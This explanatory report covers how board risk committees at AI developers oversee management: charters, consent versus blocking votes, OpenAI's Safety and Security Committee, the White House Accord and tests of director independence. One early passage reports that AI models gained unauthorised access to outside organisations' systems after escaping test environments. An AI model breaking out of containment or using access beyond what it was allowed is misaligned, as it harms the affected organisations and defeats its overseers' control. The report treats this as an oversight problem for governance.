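# Board risk committees at AI companies: how they challenge management and how their independence is secured

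## What a board risk committee does and why AI companies need one

A board risk committee is a small group of directors who oversee how a company handles the risks it creates and faces. Such committees are common in banking. At a company that develops advanced AI, the risks include models that help people make weapons, models that break into computer systems without being told to, and theft of the models themselves. Committee members find out what the company is doing about these risks, press executives on whatever looks weak and, where the board has given them the power, hold a plan back until executives have dealt with the problem. They do not run the tests or write the safeguards themselves. The committee's name and powers vary by company; OpenAI's is called the Safety and Security Committee.

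### Directors, committees and safety staff

Shareholders normally elect the board of directors, which sits at the top of a company. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Its members are legally accountable for how they oversee the business. Some directors, usually including the chief executive, also hold management jobs. Non-executive directors have no management role in the company. They read papers, attend a handful of meetings a year and mostly earn their living elsewhere.

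An independent director is one who meets a legal or stock exchange test for having no disqualifying ties to the company. Not all non-executive directors are independent. A partner in a venture fund that owns a tenth of the shares can be a non-executive director and still have a strong reason to want the next model released on time.

A full board doesn't have time to examine every issue in depth, so it assigns parts of its work to committees of its own members. A committee has delegated authority when the board has given it the power, usually in a written charter, to act on some matter in the board's name. Many charters only let the committee study a question and make recommendations. Suppose management wants to release a model on Tuesday and the committee thinks the tests for biological risk are inadequate. If the charter requires the committee's consent for releases, the committee can block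 this one. An advisory committee can only write to the full board, and if the board does not meet before Tuesday, the release goes ahead. The board remains responsible in both cases, and it can ordinarily take back any power it has delegated.

Most AI developers also have an internal safety group, which outsiders easily confuse with a board committee because the names sound alike. The internal group is made up of employees who work on safety full time, can read the code and the raw test results, and know far more than any director will. But they ultimately report to the chief executive, who sets their budget and can disband the group. The directors on a board committee oversee the chief executive. If the chief executive appoints the members of a "safety committee" and can remove them, it is an internal group, however senior they are.

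### Why the board has to look for itself

Executives of any large company know only part of what goes on inside it, and much of what they hear has passed through people who want it to look good. At AI companies, the most severe risks come from the newest research, which moves so fast that there are few settled ways to measure them. Even the biggest developers have kept some start-up habits that help them invent but make them less cautious. Regulators see mostly what companies show them. Developers also do much of the safety testing on their own models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the company that profits from a release is the main judge of whether it is safe. Directors outside management can demand internal documents and have no launch date of their own to meet.

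Recent incidents give the argument some support. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases reported by Anthropic in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These were failures of ordinary controls, which a persistent outsider can ask about without advanced training in machine learning.

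None of this shows that a committee would have prevented them. Its members are part-time and rely on management for most of what they know. They also owe their duties to the company, whose interests can conflict with the public's. Staff can treat even a well-designed risk process as paperwork, and a committee can become another formality. The existence of a committee is therefore weak evidence that a company manages risk well. Its effectiveness depends on what it can see and what happens after it objects.

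### The three lines beneath the committee

Much of what a committee sees comes from a standard division of labour that risk managers call the three lines, or three lines of defence. The isolation of a dangerous test is a convenient example because the incidents above began there.

The first line is the teams whose work creates a risk. At an AI company, it includes the evaluation team that gives a model a hacking exercise. That team builds the sealed network, confirms that the model cannot reach the internet, and watches the run.

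The second line consists of the teams that oversee how other teams manage their risks. Here it might be a security-risk team outside the evaluation team's chain of command. That team would write the isolation standard, inspect the network before the exercise, and have the authority to stop the exercise from starting.

Internal audit is the third line, and it checks the first two. Some months later, the auditors might pick thirty past exercises and compare the network logs with the standard. They would also look for evidence that the security-risk team made its inspections and did not just sign them off.

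The committee sits above all three and hears from each. Disagreement between them is often the most useful information it gets. If the evaluation team reports that every network was sealed and the auditors found two that were not, the directors have a specific problem to raise with management that they did not have to find themselves. The scheme works less well when one team writes, applies and checks the rule, which can easily happen at a young company, or when a risk is so new that only the researchers creating it understand it.

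### What counts as effective challenge

Effective challenge at an AI company means diagnosing what is wrong with the company's plans or processes and proposing practical ways to fix it. For example, a director might notice that the tests for biological weapons risk ran on an early version of the model, and propose repeating them on the final version before release. Telling every meeting that she is worried about biological weapons would not be enough.

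How well a committee can do this depends on its members' context and independence. Context is knowledge of the company's technology, people and processes. Independence is freedom from ties and interests that would bias a member's judgement towards management or the owners. The head of research has a lot of context but little independence, while a retired judge with no shares has the reverse. Increasing one tends to reduce the other, which is the main difficulty in choosing a committee's members. Independence is also partly a habit, because members have to notice where their own motives conflict with the committee's purpose and work to correct for them.

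A committee could do well on both axes and still change nothing if it lacks authority. It needs the power to act on its own findings, up to preventing a model's deployment and perhaps its training. It also needs management to bring it plans while the decision is still open, with the relevant information already gathered. Directors who first hear of a model a week before launch, after a year of spending on it, may find their veto very hard to use.

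US bank regulators had settled on a similar idea more than a decade earlier, for simpler models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. They defined a model as any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting which borrowers will default. The regulators defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

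*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of guidance it adopted in 2017, explains the incentives, competence and influence that challengers need. Incentives to challenge are stronger when the challengers are more separate from the people who build the model, and when pay and company culture support them. Competence is technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation, and the backing of higher management.

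The two definitions overlap heavily, but the differences are instructive for anyone designing a committee:

- Competence is general skill, while context is knowledge of one particular company. A distinguished professor of machine learning may have the first and, on the day she joins, almost none of the second.
- Incentives cover more ground than independence. A director with no ties to the company has no reason to go easy on management, but he may have no particular reason to work hard at it either.
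- Influence includes personal standing, which no charter can confer.
- The bank regulators built the result into the definition, so that criticism which leads to no change does not count as effective. The definition for AI companies puts more on the challenger, who must arrive with a workable remedy.

The bank regulators had in mind mainly the specialists who check a bank's models, and they gave directors a less direct role. Directors were to set up an organisation-wide approach to model risk with senior management, and to make sure that the risk stayed within what they were willing to tolerate. Applying the three conditions to the directors themselves therefore extends the guidance, though in a natural way.

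According to the FDIC's text, people who use a model do challenge it, but they are less likely to question an outcome that suits them. Much the same applies at an AI company, where a product team would probably complain about a safety filter that turns away paying customers and say much less about one that lets too much through. A committee that hears only from the business side will therefore learn which controls are too strict but miss many that are too loose.

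People still cite SR 11-7, but it is no longer in force. The three regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the notice in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the OCC's copy. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge but defines it slightly differently. Effective challenge now calls for appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. Independence replaces incentives in the definition, and the remark about pay and culture is gone, although the regulators still list misaligned incentives among the conflicts of interest a bank should deal with.

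The new guidance is also softer. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. The regulators excluded generative AI (systems that produce content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the guidance because these systems are new and changing quickly. An AI developer can borrow the idea of effective challenge from banks, but it cannot claim that bank regulators have endorsed it for models like its own.

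### The White House Accord

The most direct call for board committees at AI companies now comes from the White House. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, the most advanced ones. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, citing a White House statement.

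| Layer | What each company committed to in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| 2. Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
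| 3. External auditor or evaluator | Work with an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| 4. Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other layers | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording of the fourth layer, under which each company is to name "an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee supervises the staff who run the controls, as well as internal and external auditors and evaluators, and receives their reports. It must also ensure that the company remedies any issues they identify, a strong duty that makes the directors answerable for the repair as well as for having read the report. But the clause gives the committee no power to match that duty. It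 does not define "independent", grant a right to delay a release, or specify how many directors the committee needs or what they should know, so each company can settle those points for itself.

The December timetable weakens the fourth layer a little further. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but they will only "aim" to have the committee meet a month later, and that meeting is meant to review compliance with the Accord, a narrower task than overseeing the controls. If a company hires its auditor in December and the committee first meets in late January, management will probably have chosen the auditor the committee must rely on. A company could avoid this by convening the committee early and letting it choose the auditor.

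The Accord has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and spoke of the companies policing themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. For now, there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The Accord also covers only some AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign.

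### What the law requires of boards

European law comes closer to the subject, though indirectly. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Providers can meet them by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that signatories may withdraw at any time.

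The Code's text on these models is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs must adopt a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 1.1 the framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing those risks, but the measure does not mention a board or a committee. The rules for the allocation itself are in Commitment 8, and anyone drafting a committee charter for a signatory should work from that text.

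In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarizes the state legislation as requiring transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, with safety audits in Illinois. It adds that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The requirements it describes fall on companies, and it does not mention any state requirement to set up a board committee. But the summary is only a few lines long, and a clause on internal governance could affect directors without using the word "board". A company's lawyers should check each statute for such a clause before they advise that the board has no duty under it.

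Two federal proposals would go further. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say shares many of the Accord's principles, including strong corporate governance. In 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, require companies that issue securities to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. The recommended rule would not set a minimum standard for that oversight.

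## Deciding what the committee can decide

Neither the White House Accord nor the laws described above settle what a board risk committee can decide, so the board must do so in the committee's charter. The wording matters mainly when members disagree about a release, when one of them has a conflict of interest, or when a deadline passes without a vote, because in those cases two similar charters can lead to opposite results.

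### Which decisions reach the committee

The release decision is the obvious one to include, because outsiders can misuse a model once they can reach it. But a committee with power only over releases can do nothing about some of the worst outcomes, which can happen before release. The incidents described above began in test environments, and a thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) before any customer has used it.

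OpenAI's safety framework allows for this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff sort dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release and, if the capability is in hacking, before large-scale use inside the company as well. A model with Critical capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A charter that follows the same logic would send five kinds of decision to the committee:

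- The start of a large training run. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but directors can ask whether the company's security is good enough for the model it expects to get, and at what points it will stop to test.
- Internal deployment. Employees and AI agents may work with a model on the company's own code well before its release, with no launch date to prompt a review.
- Release, including any later decision to widen access or remove a safeguard.
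- Changes to the safety framework, which sets the standard for the other decisions.
- The appointment and dismissal of the people who lead safety work. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates appoints the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that recommends safeguards, and can also take decisions without it. Directors who rely on that group's judgement have good reason to want a say in who chairs it.

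A committee that meets a few times a year cannot vote on every minor update. The usual solution is a threshold, for example that only models with High capability go to the directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. A charter can guard against self-serving judgements by letting any one committee member require the committee to review a decision that staff have placed below the threshold.

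### Advice, blocking and consent

A charter can give the committee more than an advisory role in two ways. It can let management go ahead unless the committee votes to stop it (a blocking rule), or require management to wait until the committee votes to approve (a consent rule).

When a company ignores its advisers, they can do little except resign. In 2022, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a plan for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, a panel of outside advisers. Nine of the eleven members resigned, effectively ending the board. Directors are better placed because they can raise the matter again at the full board and vote there. Even so, a committee that can only advise depends on the goodwill of people who may have already made up their minds.

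Under a blocking rule, committee members have to learn of a plan, understand it and gather their votes before launch day, or the launch goes ahead. Under a consent rule, management has to bring them the evidence, and the model can't launch until their questions are answered. Consent therefore suits a committee of part-time directors who know less than the staff.

Requiring the committee's consent has drawbacks. A cautious or badly organised committee can delay a harmless product, or one that fixes a fault in an older model. Members who approve each launch also become partly responsible for it, which may make them slow to admit later that it was a mistake. Executives may treat the committee's approval as the end of their own responsibility. These drawbacks grow with the number of decisions that need consent, so a sensible charter would require it only for the few that are dangerous and hard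 to undo, such as the release of a model with High capability, and give the committee a right to block the rest.

### Two doubters on a committee of four

Suppose a committee has four members and its charter requires three votes for any action. Management wants to release a model. Two members are satisfied that it is safe and two have doubts.

Suppose a committee needs three votes to act and splits two to two on whether to release a model. Under a blocking rule, the model ships unless the committee votes to stop it, so the split lets the release go ahead. Under a consent rule, the model ships only if the committee votes to approve it, so the same split prevents the release. Under either rule, a split vote leads to whatever outcome the charter sets for when the committee does not act.

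When a member recuses themselves, or withdraws from a matter because of a conflict of interest, the number of votes needed to decide it depends on the charter. The charter may still require three votes, or it may require only a majority of the remaining members, which means two votes if three members remain and both votes if two remain.

| Who withdraws | Three votes still needed, blocking rule | Three votes still needed, consent rule | Majority of the rest, blocking rule | Majority of the rest, consent rule |
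|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Ships | Held | Ships | Held |
| One satisfied member | Ships | Held | Held | Held |
| One doubter | Ships | Held | Ships | Ships |
| Two satisfied members | Ships | Held | Held | Held |
| Two doubters | Ships | Held | Ships | Ships |
| One of each | Ships | Held | Ships | Held |

If the charter still requires three votes, recusals never change the result in this example, but they make it harder for the committee to act. After one recusal, the remaining three members must be unanimous. After two, the committee cannot act at all. Under a blocking rule, the model is then released even if both remaining members think it is dangerous. Under a consent rule, it is not released even if both think it is safe.

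If a majority of the members without a conflict is enough, the committee can keep working, but the result may depend on who has the conflict. A satisfied member who withdraws under a blocking rule lets the doubters decide. Knowing this, he may be tempted to decide that his conflict is too small to mention.

The charter can reduce both problems by naming substitute directors in advance and in a fixed order, so that nobody can choose a substitute based on how that person is likely to vote. Sending the matter to the full board also works, but the chief executive is usually a member. A larger committee is less affected by each recusal, if the company can find enough suitable people to serve.

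### Deadlines and overruling

If the charter treats ten days of silence as approval, it turns a consent rule into a blocking rule, because members who doubt a release again have to find three votes to stop it, and have only ten days to do so. But without a deadline, a committee that never votes can hold a model indefinitely, and management could fairly object. A better clause sends the decision to the full board when the deadline passes, with each committee member's reasons in writing, and keeps the release on hold until the board votes.

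Management should need the committee's consent only to go ahead with plans such as a launch. Staff need to be able to withdraw a model or tighten a safeguard at any hour without waiting for directors. The committee also needs the right to call its own meetings. If it can meet only when the chief executive asks, its right to block a launch is of little use when one is planned for the weekend.

Because committees make mistakes, the full board should keep its power to overrule them, but the charter can make overruling difficult and visible. It might require the support of two thirds of the directors, exclude executives from the vote and oblige the majority to write down its reasons.

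A board can avoid openly overruling the committee by replacing its members instead. This is easy if a simple majority of directors can remove a member soon after a vote they dislike. Fixed terms help prevent this, as does a rule that the board may remove members only for misconduct or neglect, and never for how they voted.

### Money and advisers

A committee that must ask management before hiring an expert will find some questions hard to pursue. The charter should give it the right to choose its own lawyers, technical advisers and small staff, and a budget that the board sets in advance, preferably for several years.

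One objection is that a second team may cost a great deal and find much the same things as the external evaluator the company already pays to test a model. The committee can avoid most of that cost by instructing the existing evaluator directly and spending its own budget only when it doubts the findings.

### How OpenAI's committee acquired its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had several of these designs. The board formed it on 28 May 2024, six months after directors dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to the committee, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, along with five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the first nine members were therefore executives or staff, which made it in effect a cross between a board committee and an internal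 safety group. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

OpenAI's board reconstituted the committee that September. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an "independent Board oversight committee" of four non-executive directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, joined by D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman and the employees were no longer members. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure from the committee.

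The new committee would receive briefings on safety tests for major releases and, "along with the full board", oversee launches, with authority to delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The quoted phrase leaves open whether the committee's four members could delay a launch by themselves. The board had set out their powers in a written resolution on 15 September 2024, but outsiders know only the one line quoted in a later agreement.

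### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later set up a commercial business under its control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee that business. It changed the plan while the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, were reviewing it. Under the version completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose founding documents state a public purpose.

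Both states attached conditions. OpenAI accepted California's in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones. Four of them concern what the committee can decide:

- It remains a committee of the foundation and does not move to the company.
- It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
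- A contract between the foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.

The power to go beyond the thresholds is worth copying because it prevents management from answering an objection by pointing out that the model passed its tests. But the memorandum mentions only the power to halt a release. The committee also oversees safety in "model development", so it may be able to stop a training run or an internal deployment, but a charter meant to grant these powers should state them.

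The conditions also differ in legal strength. The rule about the mission is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which binds its directors. The approval right comes from a contract, and courts usually remedy a breach with money, though they sometimes order a party to perform. Money would do little good after a dangerous release. The foundation has more leverage through its power to dismiss the company's directors.

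The committee's powers can be changed, but the foundation must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change. This allows the state to object, but the memorandum does not require the state's approval or set a notice period. Other changes, such as a change in who controls the company, require 21 days' notice.

Inaction may also carry a legal risk. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. The group wants the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision. Any committee could do this, and without such a record an outsider would find it very hard to show why the members stayed silent.

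### Two boards with nearly the same members

The foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that at the time of the restructuring the same people sat on both boards, with one exception. The exception was Kolter, because the agreements bar the committee's chair from the company's board. The other three members of the committee therefore also served as company directors. They might approve a business plan that depended on a new model and then have to decide whether to halt that model.

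This should matter less in law than it seems to, since both boards must put the mission first on safety. But directors still have to recognise which questions concern safety and remember which board they are acting for. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors can do this consistently. If most of them came to put the company first, the foundation's power to dismiss directors would offer little protection.

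The critics also worry that the foundation may favour speed because it holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within fifteen years. They still call the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan.

The agreements contain some remedies for the overlap between the two boards. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more foundation director had to serve only on the foundation's board. California's wording refers to a "current" director, so OpenAI could comply by having someone leave the company's board instead of recruiting anyone new. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, which is an odd arrangement because the training is meant to help directors keep their distance from the company.

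Kolter's observer rights are the most useful of these provisions. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, including its separate Audit & Risk Committee. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security. As an observer he has no vote, and his rights cover only what management gives the directors, so he will not learn through them of a problem that management has kept from the board.

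The committee depends on others for help in following up what it hears. The memorandum gives it no budget, but it obliges the company to provide the foundation with staff, models and research free of charge where the foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The committee could get considerable technical help this way, but from people who work for the company it oversees. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

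### Who has the final say at OpenAI

Public accounts of the committee's power seem to contradict each other because they describe different versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* covers the first version, from December 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI makes the chief executive, or a person he designates, responsible for "all final decisions", including whether to release a model.

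Most of the contradiction disappears once it is clear whose decision is final, and when. KION's report was about the full board, five months before the committee existed. It described a process in which leadership made the release decision and the board could reverse it. The 2025 version keeps that arrangement and uses "final" for the chief executive's decision, which is the last step in the ordinary process. The committee can demand information and review his decisions, and the full board can reverse them, which is a blocking right in the terms used above.

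It is harder to establish what the committee can do without the board. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) vaguely described the committee's role as oversight of major releases. Eight months later, the memorandum with California stated that the committee already had the authority to halt a release. Kolter similarly told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm existing powers, but his example was milder. He said the committee can "request delays" until the company has taken certain precautions.

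Most likely, the chief executive decides, the committee can stop him by its own vote, and the foundation's board has authority over both. It is less clear whether he must wait for the committee to vote in favour. The term "approval right" suggests that he must, but a power to halt suggests that he can go ahead unless the committee blocks him. The September 2024 resolution and the contract between the foundation and the company probably settle this. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract to the attorney general, though it does not require publication, and Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to release the resolution.

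The committee has four members, like the one in the example, and the memorandum does not specify how many votes it needs or what happens if it is split. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether two doubters could hold back a model at OpenAI. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision is not evidence of how the committee voted.

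### Approving changes to the safety framework

A committee with full power over releases can still lose control of the standard it uses to judge them. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have to halt further development of a model that reached Critical capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Whoever writes that specification decides when the halt ends. This became a real case in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

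Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much one revision can change. Until February 2026, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the earlier policy, changes needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore had no veto, but its power to elect some of Anthropic's directors gave it influence.

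Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Critics objected that the pledge had been meant to withstand exactly this competitive pressure. A pause by one company may achieve little, but a promise that lapses when rivals are close won't bind the company when it is most tempted to cut corners. This matters for drafting a charter because the board settled the question for many future models at once, and a committee that could vote only on individual releases would have had no say in that decision.

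OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework does not reserve this decision for the committee.

The committee's role in approving the framework appears to have shrunk, at least on paper. In September 2024, OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard process, where the chief executive has the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European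 law, staff present material updates to the committee "for oversight". They also present them to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update, after the changes have taken effect.

OpenAI may still seek the committee's approval in practice, and the "effective approval right" in the California memorandum may be broad enough to require it. The procedure may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

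A charter can avoid the uncertainty by requiring the committee's consent to any change that weakens a safeguard, raises a risk threshold or removes a commitment to pause. Management could make other edits on its own and report them afterwards. Executives will sometimes disagree with the committee about whether a change weakens anything, so the charter should also let the committee decide that.

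## Choosing members and testing their independence

Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may never use the powers that a committee's charter gives them. When a board chooses members, it can start with the several tests of independence in laws and stock exchange rules. But almost none of these tests apply to a risk committee at an AI company, and they miss some of the ties that matter most.

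### The formal tests

The two main US stock exchanges, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors must also oversee the audit, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. The board itself decides who is independent and must consider any relationship that could compromise a director's judgement.

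On both exchanges, a director automatically fails the independence test if, within the past three years, the company has employed them or a close relative has been one of its executives. A director also fails if they received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, excluding fees for board work. Owning shares does not by itself disqualify anyone.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10A-3 sets a stricter test for audit committees. Members may not take any consulting, advisory or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. They also may not be affiliates, which roughly means people who control the company or are controlled by it. The rule gives the committee power to hire and oversee the outside auditor and to engage its own advisers at the company's expense. A good charter would give a risk committee similar powers.

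The only US rule of this kind that deals directly with risk committees covers banks. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a risk committee with a written charter, quarterly meetings and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. Only the chair has to be independent, so a bank could legally seat its chief executive as an ordinary member.

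Controlled companies, where one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, can opt out of several stock exchange rules. Their boards don't need a majority of independent directors, and executives may sit on the pay and nominating committees. They must still follow all the audit committee rules.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main test | Does it bind an AI company's risk committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
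| Nasdaq and NYSE general tests | Most of a listed company's board, and its pay and nominating committees | No recent job, large payments or executive relatives | No, since neither exchange requires a risk committee |
| SEC Rule 10A-3 | Every audit committee member at a listed company | No fees beyond directors' pay, and no affiliates | Only if the audit committee does the risk committee's work |
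| Regulation YY | The chair of a large bank's risk committee | No recent job at the bank and no executive relatives | No |
| White House Accord | The board committee at each signatory | "Independent", with no definition | Only as a voluntary promise |

A listed AI developer therefore faces a stricter legal test for the directors who check its accounts than for those who check its work on biological weapons risk. It is free to apply Rule 10A-3 to both groups. A signatory of the Accord that did so would also be using a definition of "independent" that outsiders could check.

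### What the tests miss

The limits on business dealings are high. On Nasdaq, a director who runs another firm automatically fails the independence test only if payments between the two companies in a year exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more. A director's data supply firm with $1 billion in revenue could therefore sell an AI company $50 million of data a year before the director failed. The NYSE's limit is $1 million or 2% of the outside firm's revenue, whichever is more, so the same supplier could sell $20 million.

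The Nasdaq limit is very generous when the director's firm is a customer of the AI company, because the limit depends on the revenue of whoever receives the payments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion. On that figure, a director could run a company that spent $1.75 billion a year on Anthropic's models without automatically failing the independence test. The board could still decide that the director was not independent, but its members would be judging a colleague.

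The exchanges' independence tests can disqualify a director who used to work for the company, but not one who hopes to work there next year. Neither exchange limits how long a director can serve and still count as independent. The UK's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a reason to doubt a director's independence. After a decade on the board, a director has usually approved most of the decisions that a critic would want to reopen.

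It is harder to write a rule about friendship. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a director of the games company Zynga and her husband co-owned a private aeroplane with Zynga's founder. No listing rule mentions sharing an aeroplane, but Delaware's Supreme Court thought it suggested an unusually close friendship, which was enough at that early stage of the lawsuit to doubt whether she could judge him impartially.

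Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, tried to measure how common social ties between directors and chief executives are. They studied the boards of 100 of the largest US companies between 1996 and 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if they had at least two things in common, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline, an industry or a mutual acquaintance. By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties were also counted.

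The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. Conventional independence on its own made no measurable difference. The measure is crude, since two engineers from Texas share a profession and a home state but may never have met, and the study shows only a correlation. Still, it gives a nominating committee a list of connections that are easy to ask about. Many senior people in AI research have worked at the same few laboratories, so most candidates will share something with the executives they would oversee.

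In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen call a director co-opted if he or she joined after the chief executive took office. In their data on large US companies from 1996 to 2010, about half the directors in the average company were co-opted. They reason that chief executives influence appointments, even where an independent committee formally makes them, and that new directors feel some loyalty in return.

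As the share of co-opted directors, those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Their pay rose without a closer link to results, and their companies invested more. Some co-opted directors were legally independent. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how well a board monitored than the usual count of all independent directors.

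Suppose a board has nine members: the chief executive and eight independent directors, six of whom are co-opted, meaning they were appointed after the chief executive. The exchange would count this board as 89% independent, but only two of the nine directors (22%) are both independent and not co-opted. The company would do well to put at least one of those two on its risk committee.

Neither study measured safety. Pay and dismissals are the easiest decisions to count, and the ones in which a chief executive has the most personal stake. A release decision is less personal but can involve far more money, so directors who struggle to refuse a chief executive a pay rise would probably also struggle to refuse a launch.

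### When founders control the votes

*Co-opted Boards* measures co-option by the share of directors who joined after the CEO took office. At a company whose founder still runs it, every outside director joined later, so the board counts as fully co-opted whatever its members are like. Outsiders can learn more about such a board's independence from who actually chose each director and who can remove them.

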